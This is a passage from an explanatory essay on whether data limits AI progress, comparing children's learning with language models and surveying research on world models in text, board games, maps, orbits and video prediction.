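| Behaviour, at 10 bits a second | 1.25 bytes a second | 7.2 × 10^7 bytes |

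The last row, which would fit on a compact disc, is no better a measure of learning than the others, because people can learn from things they never act on, and a child who squeezes a toy harder may learn something from the squeeze. The rows differ by a factor of 100 million, and nobody knows which part of that range contains the amount of data a child learns from. A match between one row and the size of a training set is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion.

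People blind from birth reach normal intelligence without any of the visual data, so the 10^14 bytes cannot be necessary for human-level thinking. This doesn't show that text would be enough, since blind children still learn about objects by touching, moving, listening and dropping things.

Text also contains abstractions that other people have already worked out, an advantage that the byte count doesn't measure. LeCun gives two good examples, though he uses them to explain why science needs abstraction. The planets' apparent wandering back and forth across the sky made sense once astronomers realised that the Earth also goes round the Sun. The gas law PV = nRT predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position of every molecule. A child would not arrive at the first idea by watching the sky for four years, and the second can be written in a handful of bytes. LeCun could fairly answer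 that reading an abstraction is different from being able to make one, and that writers leave out whatever every reader already knows from experience.

### What evolution supplies

A common reply to comparisons with children is that evolution has already trained the human brain, over hundreds of millions of years, so a child's few years of experience are only the last stage. The size of the genome limits how far this reply can go. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits:

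3.1 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10^9 bits = 775 megabytes

The human genome can hold about 780 megabytes of information. This is an upper limit on what it can encode about the brain, because much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times as much. Children therefore cannot inherit through DNA anything like the amount of knowledge stored in a trained network.

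AlphaZero showed that a short set of rules and a good learning procedure can produce a great deal of skill. In *Daedalus*, LeCun describes eight-month-olds who repeatedly throw toys off their highchairs to watch them fall, and who are fascinated by a helium balloon that doesn't. An urge to test what is still uncertain could take up very little of the genome, yet it makes the infant collect the data it lacks. LeCun also argues that human intelligence is specialised for what evolution found useful, which implies that children start with helpful structure and don't learn everything from their 10^14 bytes of data.

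If innate structure explains much of the gap between children and machines, more video would not close it. Machines would need a better way of learning, which might also let them learn more from existing data. Researchers would then respond to the data shortage by working more on new learning methods than on new sensors.

### Learning a language from 100 million words

Language allows a more direct comparison because children and language models both learn from words. A person hears or reads roughly 100 million words by adolescence. A training set of 30 trillion tokens holds about 22 trillion words, more than 200,000 times as many. Children therefore show that a learner can master a language without trillions of words, though they also get help that a transcript leaves out, such as a parent gesturing or pointing at the object being discussed.

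In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. Individual people score close to 90 percent.

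*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best results. The top model, GPT-BERT, which learns partly by filling in hidden words, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. GPT-2, an ordinary next-word predictor, scored only 75 percent after 100 million. As in the experiments on repeated text, the training method mattered more than a tenfold difference in data.

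Language models do worse on harder grammar. On a test of constructions that linguists consider especially difficult to learn from examples, GPT-2 scored 65 percent after training on 10 million words. It did hardly better than chance at forming questions, and training on up to 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues note that children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words. The comparison also favors the models, because most of them were trained on the same text three to ten times.

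In one result from the review, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines only need to learn from what children hear. Across studies, more speech in the training data helped only sometimes. Bazin and colleagues conclude that either children and language models learn differently, or children respond to something in their surroundings that the transcripts don't capture.

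Language models learn about the world more slowly than they learn grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) also reports results on EWoK, a set of questions about everyday situations that require some common sense. Every model in its charts scored below 60 percent, where guessing would score 50, although some of the same models rivalled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a grammar test. No entry in that year's 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner.

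In February, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 competition. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the leading grammar scores on 6 May as 80.75 percent for English, 81.70 for Dutch and 78.60 for Chinese, on a separate test for each language. A later entry, Qwenfant, led the multilingual track when its developers submitted it, scoring 11 points above their baseline. Edman and Fraser (*Qwenfant*, 2026) credit part of the gain to training text that a large language model had summarised and translated, and the rest to a larger network that reads single characters. The result suggests that models learn more per word from condensed text. It does not show that a machine can learn three languages from the number of words a child encounters, because the model that prepared the text had learned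 from an enormous amount of data.

### Seeing through a child's eyes

If children learn from sights as well as words, an obvious experiment is to train a model on both, as Wai Keen Vong and colleagues did in a 2024 study in *Science*. They used video from a camera worn on one child's head, part of a collection called SAYCam. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports that the collection has 194 hours of video from this child, recorded for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 30 months. Vong's team trained on the 61 hours that had suitable transcripts, which is less than 0.4 percent of a four-year-old's waking life.

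Their model learned to match video frames with the words spoken at about the same moment. In the test, it was given a word such as "ball" and chose among four pictures from the child's own recordings. It was right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored about 67 percent. On pictures of objects the child had never seen, the small model scored only about 35 percent.

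A general-purpose network with no built-in knowledge of language can therefore learn to connect some words to things from a tiny part of one child's experience. Its lower score on new objects shows that it generalises much less well than a toddler, who can recognise a ball in a picture book after playing with one at home. The model also learned from a recording, so it could not choose where to look, ask a question or throw the ball, as a child can.

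Later projects have mainly added data. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used automatic transcription to train on all three children in SAYCam, with seven times as much material as before. BabyView, a newer collection, has more than 800 hours from 31 children, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). Together, those hours equal only about 5 percent of one child's first four years. No one has yet recorded enough to test whether a current network would learn what a four-year-old knows from everything that child has seen.

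### Learning an unfamiliar game

BabyLM and the head-camera studies measure learning from scratch. Frontier models also learn within a single conversation, picking up a pattern from a few examples while their parameters stay fixed. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test small models for this ability but found that it had not reliably developed. They cite evidence that the network circuits for it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A model may therefore need a great deal of training data before it can learn from a few examples.

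ARC-AGI-3 tests this later kind of learning with small turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took, so a model cannot do well by trying everything. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. When it launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent.

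In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and compresses a long history instead of cutting it off.

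| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with the maximum in the first. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent is the fairer measure of progress between models. The second harness is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves.

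With that harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The human standard is lower than "people solved every game" suggests, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games. Still, a system built by current methods learned these games from less experience than most people needed. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation and used them to plan sequences of moves. When ARC Prize let it run code, it also wrote programs to check its predictions against what happened. So LeCun's claim to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions is now wrong, at least for small games.

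The games are much simpler than a kitchen or a laboratory. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the model receives each screen as text, so it doesn't have to see or handle anything. LeCun already makes an exception for mathematics and code, which mostly involve manipulating symbols, and he could reasonably put these games in the same group. ARC Prize says that the games don't capture the complexity of the real world and that it is not claiming Astra has general intelligence.

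The count of actions also leaves out everything before the first move. Human players have years of experience and whatever evolution supplied. OpenAI has not described Astra's training in enough detail to show how much it practised on similar puzzles. The test games are not public, so they are hard to memorise, but Astra could still have practised on games of the same kind. The scores therefore show that a heavily trained model can learn a new task from few trials, but not that it needed little data to gain that ability.

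A person who works out one of these games will probably still remember how it works a week later, but Astra would have to work it out again unless it had saved notes or further training.

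## What language models learn about the physical world from text

LeCun's argument assumes that text teaches a model little about how the physical world works. One reply is that, to predict text well, a network may have to build an internal world model that tracks the state of things and predicts how they change. The claim that a network "has a world model" can mean three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others:

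- Researchers can decode the state of the world from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.
- The network uses that state to choose its output.
- The state stays correct in conditions unlike those in training.

For example, a network that gives driving directions might record the car's position but not use it to choose turns. Or it might use the position but lose track of it on an unusually long trip.

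### Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a world model in a small network, Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The researchers trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

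The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. It had not simply memorised games, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

The researchers decoded the board with probes, which are small separate models that take a network's activations as input and predict some fact, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 percent when applied to an untrained network, so the low error rate came mostly from what the trained network had learned rather than from the probe.

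The simplest probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that simple probes also worked when pieces were labelled by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by color. A probe can therefore fail even when the model contains the information, because researchers looked for it in a different form from the one the model uses.

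A probe can find information that the network does not use. To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output showed one disc as the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that fitted the altered board, although the list of moves it had read was the same, which is good evidence that it used the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board's layout.

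### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models, which were trained on ordinary text, the names of almost 40,000 places. They then trained a probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. With the largest model, the probe scored 0.91 on places left out of its training, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Similar probes scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books.

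The probe could have scored well even if the model had no map. If the activations recorded only which country a place was in, the probe could learn where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out. This raised the error for the missing country from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes put the country's places in roughly the right position relative to other places, but not at the right coordinates.

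So text alone can teach a model a lot of geography. The map is much less accurate for places that people write about less, and the score was only 0.36 for schools, churches and other sites within New York City. Knowing where places are also doesn't let a model predict how things move or break, and Gurnee and Tegmark describe the map only as a basic ingredient of a fuller world model.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

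In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that some common tests of world models are too easy. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions without using any information about the board.

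For a harder test, they trained models on routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from the shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and one from random walks. The researchers then replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. They also gave the models pairs of different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether the models allowed the same continuations after both. This check is labeled "consistency" in the table.

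| Training routes | Training tokens | Consistency (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Without detours, 97 percent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible, but a few forced turns made it fail. The random-walk model performed much better with detours, but the researchers concluded that its map was incoherent too. The street map they reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

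Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90 percent of the time. To test whether the model used this position, they edited the activations to encode a different intersection next to the taxi's destination. The model then chose the turn that was correct from the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases, and it never chose that turn without the edit.

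Most of the model's failures came from losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can override it. This was especially common late in long trips when the destination was still far away, a situation that made up 0.1 percent of the training data but 5.4 percent of one of the tests. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of trips with an illegal move fell from 8.5 to 2.7 percent. Many trips in a test with forced detours still failed, with the success rate rising only from 63 to 72 percent.

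This reanalysis did not find a good map in the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 percent of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17 percent in the model trained on altered street lengths. Both models did track the direction of the destination, which may be how they gave good directions without a good map.

### Planetary orbits

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits would discover Newton's law of gravity. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, scoring above 0.9999 on the same scale from 0 to 1.

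They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the force as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. After seeing the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. The researchers repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's predictions. It found a different, meaningless formula for each sample, such as one that depended only on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

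Part of this test was very hard because a light planet's path barely depends on its own mass. To compensate, the researchers gave the model two known forces for each test orbit. For our solar system, they also rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass did not matter, and the model still failed.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token, so at the start of training the model did not represent neighbouring bins as close together in space. It never learned this well enough to measure distances accurately, which is necessary for calculating gravity.

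Liu and colleagues gave their own models ordinary coordinates, with some noise added during training. A model that saw the last 100 positions learned the shape of each orbit. Probes for the size and orientation of the ellipse scored about 0.998, while probes for the force scored about 0.9. This resembles the work of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. A model that saw only the last two positions did the reverse, and probes for the force scored 0.999. The equation for a small time step Δt helps to explain why:

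next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The two known positions supply everything needed to predict the next one except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The model therefore has to work out something equivalent to the force.

This shows that the same kind of network can learn either description, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, which made the problem easier, and they chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They showed that a probe could decode the force, but did not test whether the model could use it for a new task, as Vafa and colleagues had.

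### From small models to frontier models

These small models use the same basic method as large language models, and researchers know exactly what data the models were trained on. But each was trained on only one tiny, simplified world. A frontier model doesn't have to discover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, because its training text states the law many times. It can also reason before it answers, and it may be able to write a program that simulates the orbit. The experiments show that a model can predict well without having a good world model, but they cannot show how good a frontier model's world model is.

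Both Vafa studies also include small tests of large language models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people in three seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were allowed. It scored 0.21 for consistency, where 1 is perfect.

In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. A model that recognised the pattern could have worked out the rest easily. In the example they print, the squared distance from the sun is about 728 at a point where the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, and about 657 at the last point. The force there should be

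2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × 728 / 657 = 3.22 × 10⁻⁵

Most of the models' predictions were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the training data of all three, so this looks like a failure to recognise when the law applies rather than a lack of text about it. The three were leading models in mid-2025, but newer ones might do better, as GPT-6 Astra's success at working out the rules of unfamiliar games suggests.

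### Marcus's objection

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus defines a world model as a lasting, stable representation of things in the world that a system can update. A video game has one because it stores where each character is and what they carry. Ants seem to have one, since they keep track of their position as they wander and can return straight home.

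Marcus argues that language models lack world models. Nobody can point to the place in a network that stores everything it knows about a person, or to the procedure that updates it. He thinks this is why language models invent facts, such as that the American actor Harry Shearer is British. He accepts Othello as the only solid example he knows of a world model inside a generative AI system.

The taxi model now seems to be another example, since it stores a map of Manhattan and keeps a running record of its position, somewhat as an ant does. But it also loses track of its position in unfamiliar situations, which supports Marcus's complaint about stability. Another reply to Marcus is that current systems can keep explicit records outside the network by writing notes, running programs or using databases. He considers web search and similar tools only a partial fix. His argument is therefore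 stronger against a language model working alone than against a system with memory and tools.

### A proof that general agents need world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a more general reply. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. The theorem has several conditions:

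- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state and has at least two possible actions.
- The next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation with the same goal.
- For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

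P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state. By observing only the agent's choices, researchers can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose an agent must choose between making a lever open a door at most 30 times in 100 tries and making it open the door more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. Researchers can estimate how often the lever works by changing the number 30 and seeing when the agent switches goals.

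If an agent handles goals of 51 steps and δ is 0.1, the estimate for an event with a 50 percent chance is off by at most 11 percentage points. For an event with a 1 percent chance, the maximum error is 2.1 points, more than twice that probability. The agent could therefore meet this standard without having learned anything about some rare events. Richens and colleagues separately prove that agents whose goals cover only the immediate result of their next action do not need a world model.

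The real world does not meet these conditions, because it is not finite in any useful sense and no agent sees all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random, although the model that can be recovered from a partly random agent's choices is less accurate.

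The theorem also doesn't show that any current system is general enough for it to apply. It rebuts the claim that a system could become a general agent without any world model, but not Marcus's claim that language models lack a good one. The predictions it guarantees are implicit in the agent's choices and need not look like a database that someone could inspect. The theorem also gives some support to people who expect a barrier, because a general agent has to learn how its environment works. Richens and colleagues expect an agent will have to learn some of this while acting, at a speed limited by how fast it can interact with the world.

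### Missing data, the training objective or the test

The training objective explains the failure with orbits better than a shortage of data does. The model had 20 billion tokens of noise-free data, and a planet's path reveals the direction of the force on it and how the strength of that force changes. But the objective rewarded the model for predicting positions, and Liu and colleagues found that models that were given more past positions and learned ellipses predicted better than models that learned forces. Learning Newton's law helps a model only if it also has to solve other kinds of problem.

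For models trained on taxi routes, the variety of the data seems to have mattered more than the volume. Shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. The model trained on altered street lengths had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route model but was no better at handling detours. The random-walk model was far better, with less than three times as much data as the altered-length model. The comparison is imperfect because the models also differed in size.

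Beckmann and colleagues also trained a smaller random-walk model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. With this added objective, the share of street connections that they could decode rose from 82 to 95 percent, but success with detours rose only from 77.5 to 78.5 percent.

Human writing may have the same weakness as the shortest routes, because people usually publish their results and leave out their failed attempts. If so, more text of the same kind would not fill this gap in coverage. Learning by trial and error might, because a model that acts for itself will make mistakes and have to recover from them.

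Board games, street maps and simulated orbits are much simpler than everyday physics, so experiments with them cannot explain the weakness in spatial reasoning that the International AI Safety Report found. Whether a stack of wet plates will slide depends on friction, shape and small movements that people rarely write down. A model may have to learn such things from video, robots or measurements.

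## Learning how objects behave from video

A video of a stack of wet plates shows whether the stack slides, even if nobody writes about it. If models can learn how objects behave from video, the lack of physical detail in human writing need not limit AI.

### How much video there is

YouTube has said that its users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute:

500 × 60 × 24 × 365 = 263 million hours a year

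Ten years of uploads at that rate come to 2.6 billion hours, about 160,000 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. This estimate is rough, because the upload figure is several years old and other platforms hold much more video. Developers have trained on very little of this video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that learned from slightly over 1 million hours, and NVIDIA trained its video generator Cosmos on 20 million hours.

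Video is so repetitive that the number of hours overstates how much a model can learn from it. When Assran and colleagues enlarged their dataset from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy on six tests of recognising objects and actions rose by only 1 percentage point. In a separate experiment, filtering the YouTube videos raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. They drew 24 percent of the samples in their final mix from two collections of short action clips that total less than 800 hours, and only 19 percent from about 1.6 million hours of general YouTube video. The tests cover only recognition, so they may miss some of what a model learns about physics, but the amount of useful video must still be much smaller than the total.

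### Predicting frames or predicting representations

One approach is to train a model to generate the next frames of a video. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains how Genie, a series of models from Google DeepMind, does this. First, an encoder learns to compress each frame into a smaller set of numbers, z, and a decoder learns to turn those numbers back into a picture. Another network then compares consecutive frames and picks a code, a, for whatever changed between them. The main network, F, learns to predict the next compressed frame from the current one and the code:

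z(t+1) = F(z(t), a(t))

The videos don't need action labels, because the model learns its own codes for actions. After training, a person can choose the code at each step, for example by pressing a key, and the model generates what happens next. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, lets a user move for several minutes through a world generated from a text prompt, at 24 frames a second. The company has published little about Genie 3's design.

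LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which never draws a picture. V-JEPA 2 learns in four steps:

1. The training program cuts a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, called representations.
3. A predictor estimates the representations of the hidden patches.
4. A second encoder computes the representations from the complete clip, and training reduces the difference between the two.

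The model could make the difference zero without learning anything, by giving every clip the same representation. To prevent this, the second encoder is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the first, and training never adjusts it directly.

LeCun's argument against predicting pixels is that most of them are unpredictable and don't matter. No model can predict where each leaf on a tree will be in two seconds, but a model that has to draw the tree must put every leaf somewhere. A JEPA can omit the leaves from its representation and use its capacity for things it can predict, such as the path of a ball.

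An older form of the argument was that predicting pixels produces blur. Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A model trained to give a single prediction with the smallest squared error per pixel does best by drawing a half-transparent ball on each side. Modern generators mostly avoid this by picking one possible future at random and drawing it sharply, but they still have to spend compute on details such as the leaves.

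People who build generative simulators reply that a complete picture is useful. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls video generation a direct and comprehensive route to a world model. A person can inspect a generated video for mistakes, and a robot or software agent can practise inside a generated world. Discarding detail is also risky, since the film of water between two plates covers few pixels and is hard to predict but may determine whether the stack slides. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that some JEPA encoders leave out physical information that planning needs, even when they do not give every clip the same representation. Training the encoders to predict physical quantities too made plans based on them succeed more often.

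Some evidence also supports LeCun. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a comparison of video models in which learning to predict, rather than to reconstruct the input, made their internal representations more informative about actions. But Genie's main network also predicts compressed frames rather than raw pixels, so the two approaches are more alike than the dispute makes them seem.

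### What V-JEPA 2 can do

After training on a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 could fill in missing parts of a clip but could not take a robot's possible actions into account. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of the arm's movements. People had controlled the arm remotely, and the clips had no labels showing what the task was or whether it succeeded.

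To control the arm, the researchers gave the model a picture of the goal. The model predicted the representation that each of 800 possible movements would lead to, and kept the movements whose representations were closest to the goal's. It refined these over 10 rounds, and the arm carried out the best one. The process then repeated with a new image of the scene. The researchers tested this on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, with 10 trials per task in each laboratory.

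They compared it with Octo, which learns to imitate recorded robot movements, and with a version of Cosmos trained further on robot video.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, both laboratories | Octo, both laboratories | V-JEPA 2, second laboratory | Cosmos, second laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
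| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

The comparison with Cosmos favours JEPA, although Cosmos was trained on about 20 times as much video. Planning speed was part of the reason. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, even though it evaluated only 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. The test shows that JEPA was more practical for planning in 2025, but not how well Cosmos would have done if it had evaluated as many candidates as V-JEPA 2.

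The tasks were also easier than they sound. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, so the model did not have to infer that it should grasp the cup first. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. A full sequence of 18 movements takes about five minutes, at 16 seconds per movement. With 20 trials, a success rate of 80 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 58 to 92 percent.

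Work published in 2026 addresses several of these weaknesses. V-JEPA 2.1 retains more spatial detail, according to *DepState-JEPA* (2026), which adds depth measurements. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several world models, with the higher ones predicting over longer periods, so that a system can plan further ahead. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains its encoder and predictor together from raw video. With 15 million parameters, it did well on a range of simple control tasks and planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained models. None of these systems is close to being able to clear a dinner table, which LeCun gives as an example of what robots can't do.

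### Laws of motion or the nearest example

A video model could predict well either by learning how objects move or by copying what happened in the most similar training video. Bingyi Kang and colleagues tried to tell these apart in *How far is video generation from world model* (2024). They used a simple simulator to make videos of balls that rolled at a constant speed, flew in an arc or collided, and trained models to continue a video from its first few frames.

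Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the generators were almost perfect, and they improved with more data and larger networks. Outside that range, their errors were about ten times larger, and neither more data nor larger networks fixed them. A generator trained only on fast balls, then shown the start of a video with a slow one, tended to speed the ball up. When the training data included mirror images, so that fast balls rolled in both directions, the slow ball sometimes turned round. A model that had learned that a freely rolling ball keeps its speed and direction would make neither mistake. The generators also matched a new object to their training examples by colour first, then size, speed and shape.

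Kang and colleagues had better results with new combinations of familiar objects. When they increased the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that broke the laws of physics fell from 67 to 10 percent. This suggests that varied video can teach a model a lot about ordinary situations, since most of them recombine familiar things. The result is less encouraging for conditions nobody has filmed. The generators were small and trained only on simulated shapes, so larger models trained on real video may do better.

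Physics-IQ tests such models with real experiments. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments, including colliding solids, flowing liquids and magnets. They filmed each one twice from three angles. Each video lasts eight seconds. The model is given a description and either the first three seconds or only the last frame of those three seconds, and it generates the remaining five. A program then compares where, when and how strongly things move in the generated and real videos.

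People cannot draw five seconds of video by hand, so Physics-IQ has no human score. Instead, a score of 100 percent means that a generated video matches a recording of an experiment as closely as a second recording of the same experiment does. No model reached 30 percent in the original study, and how realistic a video looked had little to do with its score. In *Inference-time physics alignment of video generative models with latent world models* (2026), Jianhao Yuan and colleagues reached about 63 percent. They combined the two approaches by having a generator produce several candidate videos and using V-JEPA 2 to favour the ones that best matched its predictions.

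Some of the early failures came from flaws in the benchmark. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-IQ Verified* that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear descriptions and 59 had irrelevant movement that affected the scores. In one experiment, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The ball's speed was not clear from a single frame or given in the original description, so even perfect knowledge of physics would not have been enough to predict the result. After the corrections, 4 of the 15 possible pairs among six generators changed order. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, partly because it had gained more than the others from the irrelevant movement. Small differences on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one generator is better than another.

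*IntPhys 2* (2025) tests a simpler skill, telling possible events from impossible ones. Psychologists test babies similarly, by checking whether they look longer at impossible events. The videos come from simulated environments and cover four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move without jumps, and do not pass through each other. People were almost always right, while most models scored about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

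Earlier in 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues had obtained much better results with the first V-JEPA model. Its prediction error was higher for the impossible event in 98 percent of pairs from the original IntPhys benchmark, which has simpler scenes. Even a version trained on a single week of video did better than chance. A little video therefore seems to be enough for a model to learn basic principles in simple scenes, but applying them in cluttered scenes seems much harder. More video may not solve that, since a one-year-old baby has been awake for only about 4,000 hours.

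### Watching and intervening

A model that predicts every video correctly may still not know what causes what. Suppose a toy train has two cars hooked together, and the motor is in one of them. You can't see which. The cars always start, move and stop together, so in either case

P(rear car moves | front car moves) = 1

A viewer who starts out thinking the two designs are equally likely will still think so after a million hours of footage, because every frame is equally probable under both.

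Unhooking the front car and lifting it off the track while the motor runs settles the matter. Using the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which "do" marks an action from outside:

P(rear car moves | do(remove front car)) = 0 if the motor is in front, 1 if it is in the rear

The practical difference matters to anyone who wants to repair the train, although it makes no difference to predicting the footage.

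Watching can still reveal causes. Many online videos show people lifting, pushing, unplugging and breaking things, and a video of a child removing the front car would teach a viewer as much as doing it, provided the viewer knows why the child removed it. If children remove the front car only once the batteries are flat, the rear car will always stand still afterwards. A viewer who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that the motor isn't in the rear car, even when it is. Someone who chooses when to remove the front car can avoid this mistake.

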